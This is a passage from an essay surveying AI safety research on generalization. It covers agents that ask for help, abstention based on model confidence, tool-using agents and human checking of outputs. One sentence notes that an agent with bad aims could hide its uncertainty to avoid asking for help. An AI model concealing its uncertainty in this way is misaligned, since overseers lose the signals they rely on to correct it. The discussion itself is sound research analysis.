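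In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a recent evaluation on the version of CoinRun with moved coins, where the policy could hand over to an expert for the rest of a level. When the methods asked for help equally often, established detectors of unusual inputs did no better than asking at random. Asking when the policy's most likely action had a low probability did better, though no method had more than moderate success. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually face. Asking with a fixed chance at every step also worked well, because a policy that had missed the coin stayed in the level longer and so had more chances to ask. Those extra chances would not help if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

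Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. Chat models' probabilities for their answers did not match how often they were right, but correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. That is enough for abstention, because a threshold only has to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but abstaining below 85% would remove all its errors.

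### Agents that ask for help

In a research agenda, Plaut argues that agents in the real world will always meet situations where their training leaves the right action unclear. A robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops has no evidence about whether knocking over a vase is acceptable. Training can include vases, but not everything else that might appear, and people can't watch every agent constantly. Plaut therefore proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

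The evidence for this proposal is limited but encouraging. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. The study didn't test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what helped.

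The agenda also includes theorems for settings where a mistake can be permanent. If one of two unfamiliar doors leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting failure, an agent can't learn safely by trying them. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help at a rate that falls towards zero. Their proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The CoinRun result shows how hard the second assumption is to meet.

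An agent with bad aims could also hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and intends the approach as part of training an agent to be unsure of its objective, not as a monitor for catching a deceptive one.

### Agents that use outside resources

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in their paper on agentic systems that adapting a model is often the wrong response to a shift. A question about yesterday's news requires a search, and multiplying twenty-digit numbers exactly requires a calculator, while an unfamiliar kind of image may require adaptation. They propose systems that diagnose the kind of shift, choose between several responses, use resources outside the model and check the result, trying again if the check fails. The responses include abstaining and passing the problem to a person.

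This is a proposal without new experiments. Its central proposition is that a model with outside resources can handle every input the model could handle alone, plus any that the resources make possible. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "tautological by design". It concerns what some sequence of actions could achieve, which may not be the sequence an agent chooses. An agent that mistakes a question about recent events for a familiar one won't search. The diagnosis therefore has to generalise too, and the CoinRun detectors show that it can fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues concede that searches can return wrong documents and that errors can compound over several steps, but they argue that people can inspect a document or a tool's output more easily than a model's internal computation.

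### When people can check the outputs

Checking a model's outputs can remove the need to trust that the model will generalise, if the check covers everything that matters. For example, if a model proposes a school's timetable, software can reject any timetable that gives a teacher two classes at once, however unusual the school is. The model may fail to find a valid timetable, but the school won't use an invalid one. If some valid timetables would exhaust the teachers, however, the check is incomplete, and the school still depends on the model to avoid them.

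People don't need to check every output if they are able to check whichever ones they choose. A hospital can have doctors re-examine a random sample of patients and use the results to measure the model's errors or retrain it. The sample comes from the test distribution, so the hospital doesn't have to assume that performance elsewhere carries over. This works for frequent mistakes that people can correct, but it doesn't protect against a single irreversible mistake, which the hospital would have to catch before acting on the output.

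Sometimes people can check a model only on easier cases of the same task. A hospital can test one-year survival forecasts after a year, but it may have to act on twenty-year forecasts long before anyone knows whether they were right. Accurate one-year forecasts are some evidence that the longer ones are accurate too, but relying on the longer ones still means trusting the model to generalise beyond the cases people can check.

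The problem is even harder when the behaviour we can check is of a different kind from the behaviour that matters. Suppose a system learns a concept of health by classifying patients, then uses it to design treatments unlike any that exist. Doctors can confirm that it classifies today's patients correctly, but this doesn't test whether its concept still matches health in a body altered by such a treatment. A familiar-looking input or a confident prediction wouldn't show this either.
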